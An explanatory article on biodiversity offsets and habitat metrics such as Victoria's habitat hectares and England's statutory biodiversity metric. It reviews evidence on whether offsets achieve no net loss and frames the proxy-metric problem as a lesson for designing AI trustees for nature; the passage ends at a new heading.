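# Biodiversity offsets, habitat metrics and what they warn about AI trustees for nature

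## What are biodiversity offsets and nature metrics, and why would a trustee for nature use them?

A biodiversity offset is a conservation gain made in one place to compensate for a loss that development causes in another. If a company drains a marsh to build a port, the government may require it to pay for a new marsh elsewhere. To decide how much gain makes up for a loss, officials need a way to measure nature. Many use a simple score that combines a habitat's area, type and condition. Others put a price on the benefits that people get from an ecosystem. Offsetting dates from the 1970s, so there is a long record of what happens when people manage nature using such measures. That record also bears on how an AI trustee for nature would behave. An AI trustee is an AI system that acts for a party unable to instruct or correct it, in this case the natural world. Its designers would have to decide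 what it should try to increase.

### How an offset works

Most offset policies rest on the mitigation hierarchy, which sets the order in which a developer should deal with harm to nature. A builder who wanted to put houses on a four-hectare hay meadow, for example, would first try to avoid the harm, perhaps by choosing another field. The builder would then try to reduce it, by building fewer houses or working outside the nesting season, and next repair what damage they could on the site itself. They would use an offset only for the harm that remained, perhaps by paying a farmer ten kilometres away to restore a worn-out pasture to flower-rich meadow. The OECD's *Biodiversity offsets*, a survey of current practice, describes avoidance as the most effective of these steps. It also reports that only about a quarter of the countries with offset policies require offsets to come last.

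To meet the obligation, the builder can arrange the restoration directly, buy credits from a mitigation bank, or pay a fee into a fund that an agency later spends on conservation. A mitigation bank is a business or public body that restores land and sells the measured gain in units. The OECD notes that fees paid into a fund often don't meet a strict definition of an offset, which requires a quantified match between what is lost and what is gained. For example, a grant to a school nature programme might be welcome compensation, but nobody could show that it equals four hectares of hay meadow.

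Offsetting usually aims for no net loss, which means that gains at least equal losses. A more demanding aim is net gain, where gains exceed losses by a set margin. Under England's version, biodiversity net gain (BNG), most developments have had to raise their score by at least 10% since February 2024.

Both aims depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose the builder restores nothing and instead pays to protect an existing eight-hectare meadow elsewhere. This is an avoided-loss offset, which earns credit for protecting habitat that is said to be at risk. The builder's consultant claims that the second meadow has a 50% chance of being ploughed. On that assumption, protection saves an expected four hectares (8 × 0.5), the same area as the houses cover, so the planning office records no net loss even though the district's meadow has shrunk from twelve hectares to eight.

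The 50% figure is the crediting baseline, the assumed future against which officials credit gains. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the offset, and nobody can observe it. If the true risk was 10%, protection saved only 0.8 hectares, and the exchange left the district 3.2 hectares worse off than it would otherwise have been. An accurate baseline would have required the builder to protect forty such hectares instead of eight. Maron, von Hase and colleagues point out in *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future* that this gives developers an incentive to exaggerate the danger.

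A related test is additionality, which means that the gain would not have happened without the scheme. If the owner of the eight-hectare meadow never meant to plough it, the payment bought nothing additional. Restoration can also fail this test, for example if the farmer with the worn-out pasture already had a government grant to restore it.

Some governments avoid guessing about the future by comparing outcomes with a fixed starting point. Maron and colleagues name South Africa, England and Australia's Northern Territory as places whose policies require such absolute outcomes. England and the Northern Territory go further and require an absolute net gain, so the builder there gets no credit for protecting an existing meadow and has to create or improve habitat. The new meadow may still fail, or take twenty years to flower. Regulators often allow for this risk with a multiplier, which raises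 the compensation required or lowers the credit given. With a multiplier of two, the builder would have to restore eight hectares for the four destroyed.

### Where the idea came from

Offsetting began in the United States and Germany. A 1976 German nature conservation law required compensation for significant damage to habitat, according to Chandrasekhar's *In-depth Q&A* for the climate news site Carbon Brief. The American version grew out of wetland permits and shaped much of the vocabulary policymakers use today.

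In 1972 Congress banned the discharge of dredged or fill material into the nation's waters without a permit, under what became Section 404 of the Clean Water Act. The Army Corps of Engineers issues the permits, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes the environmental criteria and can veto a permit. Hough and Robertson (2009), in *Mitigation under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act*, trace how compensation entered a programme whose founders had not foreseen it. The Corps was unwilling to refuse permits that entailed serious damage, and the EPA was unwilling to veto them, so replacement wetlands became the way to let projects proceed. In 1978 federal regulations listed forms of mitigation, from avoiding an impact to compensating for it. In 1990 the two agencies agreed that impacts should be avoided first, then minimised, then compensated for. Hough and Robertson add that policymakers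 then spent nearly all their effort on compensation.

The goal of "no net loss" of wetlands was from the start a political compromise, meant to keep the national total from falling while letting builders keep building. The lower 48 states lost about 53% of their wetlands between the 1780s and the 1980s, according to a government estimate cited in the National Research Council's *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (2001). In 1987 the EPA asked the Conservation Foundation, a think tank, to look for common ground between conservation and development. E&E News' *How George H.W. Bush (eventually) rescued U.S. wetlands* describes the forum that followed, which brought environmentalists together with representatives of real estate, agriculture and energy. The people who wrote up its conclusions leaked them to both presidential campaigns in the summer of 1988, and Bush adopted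 the goal. In 1990 Congress instructed the Corps to pursue "no overall net loss".

### How far it has spread

In 2018, Bull and Strange published the first global count of implemented offsets, *The global extent of biodiversity offset implementation under no net loss policies*. They found 12,983 projects, complete or under way, covering about 153,700 square kilometres in 37 countries. They call this an order-of-magnitude estimate. Their uncertainty range for the area runs from roughly 89,000 to 179,000 square kilometres, they searched mainly in English, and some national figures came from incomplete sources. Mexico and Brazil account for almost two-thirds of the projects, although most research on offsets comes from North America, western Europe and Australasia.

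The typical offset is much smaller than the total area suggests. Three projects make up about 43% of that area, and the largest, for the Oyu Tolgoi mine in Mongolia, has a boundary that Bull and Strange describe as open to substantial interpretation. The median site covers 2.1 hectares, about half the size of the builder's meadow. Public policy drives 99.7% of the projects. The few that lenders or companies bring about voluntarily tend to be far larger.

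On 2024 data, the OECD counts at least 42 countries that require offsets in some circumstances and another 66 whose policies enable or guide voluntary ones. IUCN's *Understanding government biodiversity offset policies in the mining sector* (2017) reports that 60 countries had any government policy on offsets in 2000, and 115 did by 2017. The totals differ because researchers disagree about what counts as a policy, but the number has clearly grown since 2000. The 42 countries with mandatory rules produce 72% of the world's economic output, but many of those rules cover only certain industries or habitats. Mongolia's, for example, apply only to mining and petroleum.

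### What the numbers stand for

The three main ways policymakers value biodiversity are by area, by a composite metric and by economic valuation, and they sometimes combine them. Measured by area, the builder's meadow counts as four hectares whether it is full of wildflowers or sown with ryegrass. An area-condition metric, one kind of composite, multiplies the area by ratings of the habitat's type and quality, so a flower-rich meadow scores higher. Economic valuation starts from ecosystem services, the benefits people get from an ecosystem. An economist might estimate what the meadow's bees are worth to a nearby orchard, what it would cost to hold the same rainwater in a concrete tank, and the value of the carbon in the soil. The total could be large and still include nothing for a rare orchid that no one buys or depends on.

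Each of these figures is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal they care about, such as keeping the district's meadow plants, insects and birds. The American wetland programme shows how much a proxy can differ from the goal. As the National Research Council explains, no net loss concerns what wetlands do, such as filtering water, holding back floods and sheltering wildlife, but regulators often used the area of a wetland type instead. During the 1990s the Corps permitted damage to about 24,000 acres a year and required over 42,000 acres of compensation, an apparent gain of more than 18,000 acres a year. That tally included all the compensation that permits required, whether or not anyone carried it out. It also counted an acre of existing wetland that was only preserved or improved the same as a newly created acre, and the Corps had no data on how many acres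 were of each kind.

Some gap between proxy and goal is unavoidable, because nobody can count everything that lives in a field. Sophus zu Ermgassen, an Oxford researcher on offsets, told Chandrasekhar that many ways of measuring biodiversity have never been tested empirically, and that changes in some metrics do not correlate with changes in the real world. Pressure to raise the score can widen the gap. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target.

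### The trustee's problem

Someone who acts for nature might rely on such figures because nature cannot hold them to account. A client can tell her lawyer what she wants, complain if he neglects the case and replace him. A child with a guardian can do less, but can often say that something is wrong, and as an adult can ask what happened to the money. A river or a species cannot state a preference, object to a decision or dismiss its guardian, so the absence of complaint does not show whether the guardian has served it well or let it decline.

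Some legal systems now appoint guardians for ecosystems. New Zealand recognises the Whanganui River as a legal person and has a guardianship body with both Indigenous and Western representatives. *Advancing Legal Guardianship for Nature*, by the advocacy group Earth Law Center, recommends drawing guardians from Indigenous peoples, local organisations, activists and government, with an optional oversight commission to settle deadlocks. This model relies on who the guardians are and how they check one another, so a trustee for nature can work without a habitat metric. But courts, funders and the public still have to judge whether the guardians have done well, and a metric helps because people who disagree about what a river needs can at least agree on the length of bank with trees on it. Metrics are even more attractive for an AI trustee, because its developers need some test of success to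 train or evaluate it, and official habitat scores already exist.

Metrics also have merits, one of which is that they make losses visible. The ethnobotanist Madhu Ramnath, a sceptic of offsetting, told Chandrasekhar that in India there is seldom any stocktaking before a mine or a dam destroys a place, and that most of the impact assessments he has seen describe dense forest as scrubland. Without an agreed measurement, such false descriptions are hard to challenge. Similarly, Maron and colleagues argue that offsets look worse than protected areas partly because offset policies state a quantity they must deliver, which lets outsiders see a shortfall, while the founders of nature reserves rarely do.

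A common unit also lets a developer compare plans before building starts. Maron and colleagues describe a trial in which developers could test different layouts in software that calculated the offset each one would require. The plans they submitted did substantially less harm to biodiversity than their first drafts. The builder with the meadow might move the houses to its poorer end after seeing what it would cost to build on the better end. The trial is evidence that a score can encourage developers to avoid harm, at least when they see the score early and expect to pay.

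A number also makes enforcement easier. The National Research Council distinguishes permits that require a developer to build a wetland to an approved design from permits that require a measurable result, such as a given type of wetland or a given score for its functions. An inspector can hold a developer to a measurable result, but a developer can comply with a design requirement by digging the pond as drawn, even if nothing grows in it.

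Finally, a fixed method narrows the discretion of officials, who often work under pressure to approve. The OECD finds that ambiguous policies encourage subjective interpretation, leave offsets more exposed to the influence of powerful interests, and can make them optional in practice. The early wetland programme, with its reluctant regulators and advisory criteria, fits that description. Critics reply that the drawbacks of a fixed method outweigh this benefit. Evangelia Apostolopoulou of the Autonomous University of Barcelona, who calls the metrics "quite simplistic, mechanistic and crude", told Chandrasekhar that we should question the idea of valuing nature in economic terms at all. Her objection applies most strongly to putting prices on ecosystem services. A habitat score need not involve a price, but it still treats one meadow as a substitute for another. A guardian who rejects both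 prices and scores needs some other way to show a court that the houses would do harm.

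## How does a habitat metric turn land into a number?

The designer of an area-condition metric has to choose which features to rate, how many points each is worth, and whether more of one can make up for less of another. Two metrics show how much these choices matter. The Australian state of Victoria used habitat hectares for an offset scheme it launched in 2002, and developers in England use the statutory biodiversity metric to show biodiversity net gain.

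### Habitat hectares

Parkes, Newell and Cheal set out the Victorian method in *Assessing the quality of native vegetation* (2003). An assessor visits the site and scores ten features, worth up to 100 points in total. Seven describe the vegetation and three the surrounding landscape. The right-hand column below gives scores for an imaginary ten-hectare woodland.

| Feature | Maximum points | Example woodland |
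|---|---|---|
| Large trees | 10 | 4 |
| Tree canopy cover | 5 | 4 |
| Understorey plants | 25 | 15 |
| Lack of weeds | 15 | 9 |
| Recruitment (young plants coming up) | 10 | 6 |
| Organic litter | 5 | 4 |
| Logs | 5 | 3 |
| Size of the patch | 10 | 6 |
| Native vegetation in the neighbourhood | 10 | 5 |
| Distance to a large core area | 5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60** |

The assessor compares the site with a benchmark for the same type of vegetation in a mature, long-undisturbed state. If the benchmark for a woodland is twenty large trees per hectare and the site has eight, the site earns about four of the ten points for large trees. Because each vegetation type has its own benchmark, a naturally sparse heath doesn't score badly just because it isn't a forest.

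The last step is to multiply the area by the score. Ten hectares of woodland scoring 60 out of 100 make six habitat hectares (10 × 0.6), so the woodland counts the same as six hectares of intact woodland or twenty hectares scoring 30.

Because the ten scores are added together, a gain in one feature can cancel a loss in another. If the owner in the example fells all the large trees, the site loses four points, but clearing enough weeds to raise the weed score from nine to thirteen brings the total back to 60. Weeding takes a few seasons, while a eucalypt may need more than a century to form the hollows where parrots and possums nest. Victoria's offset rules limited this exchange through separate requirements for large old trees, but no one could detect it from the score alone. The score also doesn't count animals, so it could stay the same even if the possums disappeared.

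McCarthy, Parris and colleagues argued in *The habitat hectares approach to vegetation assessment* (2004) that a single long-undisturbed benchmark is a poor standard for vegetation that fire and other natural disturbances keep changing. For example, a heath that burned three years ago may score badly because it has little litter and few logs, even though it needs occasional fire to renew itself. They also questioned how the method combines such different features into one total. Parkes, Newell and Cheal replied in the same journal that they had designed the method for practical decisions, where planners and landowners need quick, consistent assessments of many sites.

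That is a good defence of using the score to describe a site, since a full survey of every paddock would cost more than most decisions justify. The defence is weaker when the score is used as a currency, because people buying or selling habitat hectares see only the total, not the ten separate numbers that let someone describing a woodland see that its large trees have gone.

### What Victoria counted as a gain

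To sell an offset, a Victorian landowner needed a gain in habitat hectares. The scheme recognised four kinds, according to zu Ermgassen, Devenish and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation*, who later measured its effect on woodland cover:

- **Prior management gain** rewarded landholders for joining the scheme, and corresponded to no ecological gain.
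- **Security gain** came from legal protection against clearing, such as a management agreement.
- **Maintenance gain** came from work to keep the vegetation in its current condition, such as removing invasive plants or controlling livestock.
- **Improvement gain** came from work to make the vegetation better or more extensive, such as planting.

The landowner could sell the sum of all four kinds as credits. Suppose an assessor credited a property with 0.5 habitat hectares of each kind. A developer could buy these two habitat hectares and clear vegetation worth the same amount, but 0.5 habitat hectares of the purchase would only reward the landowner for signing up. Even if everything else went perfectly, there would be a net loss of 0.5 habitat hectares.

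The reward may have had a sound reason, because without it an owner who had looked after a woodland for years might have had less to sell than a neighbour who had let one decline. But the scheme could have paid such owners in cash without letting developers count the payment as new habitat.

Security and maintenance gains depend on what would have happened otherwise, so an owner who already kept cattle out adds nothing by promising to do so. Only improvement gain requires the vegetation to get better, and even that may not last, because landowners commit to ten years of management. After that, the site should stay protected, but nobody has to manage it. As zu Ermgassen and colleagues explain, checking the condition score takes a site visit, because satellite data cannot effectively capture features such as ground plants and dead wood.

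### England's formula

England's metric uses fewer ratings and multiplies them instead of adding them. Defra's *Statutory biodiversity metric (including small sites)* (2023), which the government's environment department laid before Parliament, gives the formula for existing habitat:

biodiversity units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Distinctiveness is a fixed score for each habitat type: 8 for very high, 6 for high, 4 for medium, 2 for low and 0 for land with no biodiversity value. It reflects how many species the habitat holds, how much of it remains in England, how far the law protects it, and whether it supports species that rarely live elsewhere. Condition is scored 3 for good, 2 for moderate and 1 for poor, with 2.5 and 1.5 for habitats in between. Crops and some other habitats get a fixed condition score without a survey.

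The strategic significance factor gives a higher score to new work that matches what the area's published nature recovery strategy proposes for that spot. Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024, last updated in June 2026) allows a factor of 1.15 for such work and 1 otherwise. Existing habitat in an area with a published strategy always gets 1.

The builder's four-hectare hay meadow contains 64 units (4 × 8 × 2 × 1) if it is a lowland meadow in moderate condition, but would contain eight (4 × 2 × 1 × 1) if it were species-poor grassland in poor condition.

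For created habitat, the formula has two more factors:

created units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance × difficulty × delay

The difficulty factor allows for the chance that the work fails. It is 1 for low difficulty, 0.67 for medium, 0.33 for high and 0.1 for very high. The delay factor falls by 3.5% for each year the habitat needs to reach its target condition, to 0.700 after ten years and 0.343 after thirty. Defra took the 3.5% from Treasury guidance on how much less society values a benefit that arrives later. This economic rate does not measure what happens to displaced birds or insects before the new habitat is ready.

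If the new habitat lies outside the development site, a further factor accounts for distance. It is 1 if the habitat is in the same planning authority or natural landscape area as the development, 0.75 if it is in a neighbouring one and 0.5 if it is farther away.

### One hectare of cropland, two results

Suppose a developer has a hectare of cereal crops and can turn it into lowland mixed deciduous woodland or into "other neutral grassland", a mid-ranking category of grassland with flowers. The table is based on the assumptions that the woodland is in the high-difficulty band and takes thirty years to reach moderate condition, and that the grassland takes ten years to reach good condition. The multipliers for strategic significance and distance are both 1.

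| | Cereal crops | Woodland, moderate condition | Other neutral grassland, good condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Difficulty | none | 0.33 | 1 |
| Delay | none | 0.343 | 0.700 |
| Units | 2.00 | 1.36 | 8.40 |
| Change from crops | none | −0.64 | +6.40 |

Under the metric, replacing a wheat field with native woodland cuts the land's biodiversity value by about a third, while replacing it with grassland more than quadruples that value. The whole difference comes from the two risk factors, difficulty and delay. Before they are applied, the woodland and the grassland both score 12.

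The grassland result is robust, because even a delay of more than thirty years would leave 3.84 units. The woodland result depends heavily on the difficulty rating. The same wood would score 2.76 units and count as a gain if it were rated medium, so a single expert classification can decide whether a project appears to help or harm nature. These classifications can also be wrong. The government's version history, *Statutory biodiversity metric tools and guides*, records corrections to the difficulty multipliers for some ponds and for quarries in the small-sites calculator.

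Under the current guide, a developer can enter new woodland as a high-distinctiveness type only if it replaces high-distinctiveness woodland that the project has destroyed. Any other new wood must be entered as "other woodland", which has its own ratings, so the example does not show that the metric penalises every new wood on farmland. It applies to a developer who has felled, say, one hectare of mixed deciduous woodland in moderate condition, worth 12 units. At 1.36 units per hectare, replacing those units would take 8.8 hectares of planting, and the developer would also have to make up the units lost with the crops that the trees displaced.

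These factors give someone deciding whether to fell the wood a strong reason to leave it standing, but they also give a landowner who creates habitat to sell a reason to choose a type that is easier to create. Miles, Duffus and colleagues (2025) compared many such conversions in *An influential biodiversity market may not direct investment toward habitats of national importance* and found that those from cropland to grassland or scrub gained units more often than those to woodland or wetland.

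A developer can also improve an existing habitat, in which case the risk factors reduce only the improvement. For example, the farmer's worn-out pasture ten kilometres from the builder's meadow starts at two units per hectare. As a lowland meadow in moderate condition it would eventually score 16, a gain of 14. Defra rates the difficulty of enhancing land to lowland meadow as medium, which multiplies the gain by 0.67. If the work takes fifteen years, the delay multiplies it by a further 0.586, leaving a credited gain of about 5.5 units per hectare.

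To replace the 64 units and add the required 10%, the builder needs 70.4 units. If the farm counts as local and nothing of value remains on the building site, the builder must restore about 12.8 hectares of pasture to make up for the four hectares destroyed. The ratio is more than three to one because the pasture already has some value, which is subtracted from the gain, and the remaining gain is cut by a third for difficulty and again for fifteen years of delay. Whether 12.8 hectares is enough still depends on whether the restoration works, because the difficulty discount covers an average risk and this particular field may never become a meadow.

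### What can replace what

Multiplying distinctiveness by condition makes very different places equal. A hectare of high-distinctiveness woodland in moderate condition has the same 12 units as a hectare of medium-distinctiveness grassland in good condition. To stop developers from exchanging one for the other, Defra added trading rules:

- Developers must replace a high-distinctiveness habitat with the same habitat type.
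- They can replace a medium one with another medium habitat in the same broad group, or with anything of higher distinctiveness.
- They can replace a low one with any habitat of equal or higher distinctiveness.

For habitats of very high distinctiveness, like-for-like replacement has priority, but a developer can agree bespoke compensation with the authority, which removes the loss from the calculation. Hedgerows and watercourses have their own units, so planting a hedge cannot make up for losing a stream.

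These rules block the crudest exchanges but still allow many substitutions. Hazel scrub and bramble scrub are both medium habitats in the same group, so brambles can replace a hazel thicket. The rules also stop applying once the project reaches no net loss. A developer who has replaced 12 units of woodland with woodland can deliver the extra 1.2 units as any habitat measured by area.

The metric can treat many new trees as equivalent to one old tree. It converts each tree into an area according to the width of its trunk. A tree with a trunk more than 90 centimetres across counts as 0.0765 hectares, and a newly planted sapling usually counts as 0.0041. If all the trees are in the same condition, nineteen saplings equal the large tree before the delay factor is applied. If the saplings need thirty years to reach that condition, the number rises to 55. None of them will be a large tree by then.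 Defra classes ancient and veteran trees, along with ancient woodland, as irreplaceable. It excludes them from this exchange and requires separately agreed compensation for any loss.

The formula has no term for the number of species or the size of a patch. Ten isolated patches of grassland of a tenth of a hectare each have the same units as one unbroken hectare of the same type and condition. In Victoria the unbroken hectare could score higher, because patch size and surroundings account for a quarter of the points. In its guide, Defra asks developers to create patches large enough to function, but the metric does not enforce a minimum ratio between the area lost and the area replaced.

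The delay factor also stops falling at 0.320, which applies to any habitat that takes more than thirty years to mature. If the 3.5% annual reduction continued for a century, the factor would be about 0.03, so a habitat that needs a hundred years gets over ten times the credit that the discount rate implies. However, Defra tells assessors to set targets that are achievable in the project's lifetime or to arrange a longer agreement.

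On smaller developments, the assessor may not record condition, because the calculator for small sites automatically assigns most existing habitats a moderate condition. An unusually good patch of common grassland therefore scores the same as an average one. Developers can't use this calculator where there are priority habitats, protected sites or European protected species.

Defra acknowledges many of these limits. In its guide, it calls biodiversity units "a proxy for biodiversity" and warns that the metric is no substitute for expert ecological advice. In exceptional cases, such as restoring a river's old bends, the authority may let a project depart from the standard method if the developer can show an ecological benefit that the metric misses. These safeguards rely on someone with the knowledge and power to overrule the metric. However carefully the formula is designed, field surveys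 are needed to test whether higher scores go with more wildlife.

### Units in voluntary credit schemes

Some organisations sell voluntary biodiversity credits to companies that want to fund conservation or claim a benefit for nature. *What is a unit of nature?* (Wauchope, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a sample of the methods available by July 2024 and found that under all but one, credits were sold by the hectare. A credit also covers a set period, often one year but in some schemes a month or the whole life of the project. For example, a scheme might issue one credit for each 1% gain in biodiversity on a hectare over five years, so a hectare that improved by 10% would earn ten credits. Other credits pay for keeping a site as it is.

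Many of these methods apply to any ecosystem on land or at sea, so they allow much more substitution than the rules in Victoria or England. England's rules would not let a developer count a pond as a like-for-like replacement for a heath. Under a universal credit, a 1% gain on a Scottish peat bog and a 1% gain on a coral reef can each produce one credit, and the company that buys them can report two units of nature. Wauchope and colleagues argue that this interchangeability is "a social construct, not an ecological property". Some sellers grade their credits gold, silver or bronze by the importance of the site, so prices still reflect some of the difference between sites.

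## Have offsets delivered no net loss?

Most offset programmes that researchers have evaluated probably fell short of no net loss, although some restored wetlands and at least one large mine have done better. Many evaluations only compare what a development destroyed with what its offset gained, which can't show how much of the gain would have happened anyway. A few studies do estimate this, and in most of them the offsets added little or failed to make up for the losses.

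### Comparing losses with gains

In *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies* (2019), zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues searched the English-language academic literature published from 2003 to 2019 for studies that reported observed results of offsets. They found only 32, which came from the United States, Canada, Australia, Britain and France and covered about 2% of the mapped area of offsets worldwide. None came from Mexico or Brazil, where most offset projects are, and the reviewers acknowledge that their English-language search may have missed work there.

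Some studies covered several projects, so the reviewers had 48 policies or individual offsets to assess. Of these, 17 achieved no net loss, 15 did not, and eight achieved it on some measures but not others. The reviewers could not tell for the remaining eight, because the researchers had recorded only whether the offsets met their permit conditions.

All but one of the successes involved wetlands, and all came from creating or restoring habitat. None of the four forest studies found that offsets had achieved no net loss, and neither did any of the six studies of avoided-loss offsets. The forest result matters because about two-thirds of the world's offsets are in forests. However, the forest studies all came from Australia and most concerned avoided-loss offsets, so they can't show whether the offsets fell short because forests are hard to replace or because protecting existing forest is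 a weak way to offset losses.

Wetlands may do better because they recover faster than many other habitats, and because the American and Canadian policies are old enough for regulators to have improved them. The choice of measure may also explain part of the success. All seven programmes that achieved no net loss did so when measured by area. Where researchers compared habitat quality, the offset sites tended to be worse than the sites they replaced.

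A programme's accounts also leave out any damage it doesn't regulate. In Florida, mitigation banks restored 58,575 hectares of wetland between 2001 and 2011, but the state still lost a net 5,600 hectares a year, possibly because the Clean Water Act doesn't cover many wetlands. In Oregon's Willamette Valley, by contrast, total wetland area stayed roughly stable after the United States adopted its no-net-loss goal. Neither result shows the effect of offsetting, because other conservation policies were operating at the same time.

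Larger offsets did better. Among projects that created or restored habitat, seven of the 11 whose offset was larger than the damaged area achieved no net loss on every measure, compared with two of the 12 whose offset was the same size or smaller. Some of this difference arises because a larger area can have a higher total even when each hectare is poorer. If a developer destroys one hectare of stream with 100 fish and creates three hectares with 40 fish each, the total rises from 100 to 120.

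### Fish habitat in Canada

Canada's policy aims for no net loss in the productivity of fish habitat, which officials can't determine from a map. In *Effectiveness of Fish Habitat Compensation in Canada in Achieving No Net Loss*, Quigley and Harper tested whether 16 randomly selected projects in five provinces had met that aim. They did the fieldwork in 2000 and 2001, when the replacement habitat was four to eight years old, and paired both the damaged and the replacement habitat with undisturbed sites. They measured fish, invertebrates, algae on underwater surfaces and plants along the bank.

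Ten of the 16 projects caused a net loss of productivity. *A Quantitative Approach to Biodiversity Offset Multipliers* (van der Lee, Brook and Koops, 2026) cites this result and a related finding by Quigley and Harper that 82% of offsets broke the terms of their authorisations. The random selection makes the study more informative than a collection of cases chosen for their interest. Its main weakness is that the researchers sampled each site only once, and the number of fish in a stream varies from year to year.

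The same two researchers had earlier reviewed official files on Canadian projects, which recorded 102 hectares of compensation for 42 hectares of damage. A reader of the files alone would have concluded that the policy more than doubled the habitat it affected. The files and the field visits covered different samples, so comparing them does not measure the error in the files, but it shows why a field visit can change the conclusion.

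Some Canadian permits allowed a net loss of habitat even if developers fully complied. According to van der Lee and colleagues, a later review found that 67% of the projects it examined were allowed to damage more habitat than they had to replace.

### A century and a half to break even

New South Wales provides a larger test, though the result depends heavily on the counterfactual. Over ten years the state approved the clearing of 21,928 hectares of native vegetation and secured 83,459 hectares as offsets, nearly four hectares for each one lost. Gibbons, Macintosh and colleagues estimated in *Outcomes from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting* (2018) that the programme would take 146 years to reach no net loss of area.

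The delay is so long because 82% of the offset area came from avoided-loss offsets, and the vegetation on that land was in less danger than the policy assumed. Gibbons (2017) gave the assumed rate of loss as 0.50% a year and the actual rate as 0.13% in a talk on the study, *Lessons from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting in New South Wales*. Protecting the roughly 68,400 hectares of avoided-loss offsets would save about 89 hectares in the first year at the actual rate and about 340 at the assumed rate, while developers received permission to clear an average of about 2,190 hectares a year.

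The offsets did improve the measured quality of the vegetation, with predicted gains in 10 of the 14 features that assessors scored. But the overall gain depended on letting gains in features that are easy to restore, such as seedlings, make up for losses in features that are hard to restore, such as mature trees. Gibbons also found that developers tended to clear vegetation in fragmented landscapes, while the offsets tended to protect it in more intact ones. This can harm birds, because losing a patch of woodland affects them more where little woodland remains.

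Gibbons and colleagues also found no significant change in the long-term rate of deforestation after offsetting began, and Maron and colleagues report a similar result from Florida. Neither study supports the claim by supporters that having to pay for offsets discourages clearing, or the claim by critics that offsets give developers a licence to clear. However, a regional total could hide individual projects that developers moved or abandoned.

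The 146-year figure is an estimate based on the average clearing rate for the whole region. The true delay would be longer if landowners mostly offered land they never intended to clear, and shorter if the offsets were concentrated where clearing was most likely.

A more recent study of the state reached a similar conclusion using a different method. *Five years of offsetting native vegetation* (Gordon, Curtsdotter and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,395 assessments of developments and offsets from 2017 to 2023. On average, developers provided 4.9 hectares of offset for each hectare of development. Active restoration, such as planting, made up less than 20% of the offset area and only 7% of the credits. Most of the expected gain came from managing threats to vegetation that was already in moderate condition.

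Gordon and colleagues could not judge individual trades from their data, but they concluded that the programme as a whole is unlikely to achieve no net loss. One reason is that clearing happens at once, while the scheme's expected gains build up over 20 years. Suppose developers destroy one unit of habitat every year, and each offset replaces its unit in equal steps over the following 20 years. Even if every offset succeeds, the state will end up about ten units short and stay there until development slows. Gordon (2025) notes that the state government has since committed to reforming the scheme.

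### Victoria's two control groups

A regional average can't show what would have happened on the land that became an offset, so zu Ermgassen and colleagues compared offsets in Victoria with individual pieces of land. They used satellite images to track woodland from 2008 to 2018 on 196 offsets that landowners had registered between 2006 and 2008, and chose two control groups.

The first comparison group was land that never became an offset. From about 364,000 parcels, the researchers picked those most like the offsets in features such as rainfall, slope, soil, tree cover and distance from roads. The second group was land that its owners enrolled as offsets only between 2017 and 2019. This land was less similar physically, but its owners had also chosen to join the scheme, so they were more likely to share the early participants' attitudes.

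The researchers treated sites that already had more than 95% woodland cover as avoided-loss offsets, and the rest, where woodland had room to spread, as regeneration offsets. The table shows the extra woodland they attributed to the scheme over ten years, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Compared with similar land | Compared with future offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided-loss offsets (2,702 ha) | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
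| Regeneration offsets (501 ha) | 138 ha (95 to 180) | 74 ha (19 to 97) |
| Regeneration offsets, without one burned landholding | 120 ha (78 to 163) | No clear effect (−8 to 70) |

Protection may still have had some effect on the avoided-loss sites. Woodland cover rose by 0.2 percentage points on the offsets and fell by 1.3 points on similar land, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it were real, it would amount to about 40 hectares saved. The difference almost disappeared when the offsets were compared with the future offsets. The scheme also had little loss to prevent, since about 70% of the avoided-loss sites, including those not yet enrolled, lost no woodland in any year.

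The regeneration result is harder to interpret because the 2009 Black Saturday bushfires burned the whole of one landholding, which contained 12 of the early offsets. Woodland can return quickly after a fire whatever the owner does, so natural regrowth there could look like a benefit of the scheme. When the researchers excluded that landholding, the effect remained in the comparison with similar land but disappeared in the comparison with future offsets.

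Whichever comparison is right, the gain was probably too small to make up for the clearing. Even the highest estimate, 180 hectares over ten years, is less than the 245 hectares of native vegetation that one government document recorded as cleared in about a year. The two figures are not fully comparable because the 245 hectares include grassland and other treeless vegetation, and nobody recorded how much of the clearing these offsets were supposed to cover.

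Woodland on the offsets expanded, but so did woodland across much of Victoria after a long drought ended in 2010. The offsets would have shared in that recovery without any payment, yet a simple before-and-after study would have counted it as a success.

### Why the owners matter

The gap between the two columns of the table may come from self-selection, meaning that people who join a scheme differ from those who don't. For example, two neighbours might own identical woodland. One is a birdwatcher who would never clear it, and the other would like more pasture for his cattle. The birdwatcher signs up for offset payments because she doesn't have to give up anything she wanted to do. Ten years later her woodland is in better condition than her neighbour's, and a researcher who matched the two properties on soil and slope would attribute the difference to the payments.

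Using future offsets as the control group helps to correct this error because landowners in both groups chose to enrol. Interviews with Australian landowners suggest that the problem is real, as many join conservation schemes because they already care about the land. But zu Ermgassen and colleagues do not treat the smaller estimate as proof. The future participants may have started looking after their woodland before they enrolled, perhaps because healthier vegetation earns more credits. In that case the scheme would have improved the control group as well, and the comparison would understate its effect. Physical differences between the two groups could also explain part of the gap.

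If self-selection is common, it affects most offset markets, since they usually rely on landowners to volunteer. Buyers who want the cheapest credits tend to buy from owners who give up the least by selling them, and these owners often change their behaviour the least. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues suggest that such a scheme works more like a tax on damaging nature that funds farm subsidies. It could still discourage some development, but it would not replace what developers destroy.

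Victoria's scoring method made this worse by awarding more credits for keeping existing vegetation than for growing new vegetation. Officials justified this by citing reasonable concerns that replanting can fail and that new vegetation works less well than old. But the method didn't account for the fact that new woodland on bare pasture is much more likely to be additional than woodland that was already there.

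### American banks

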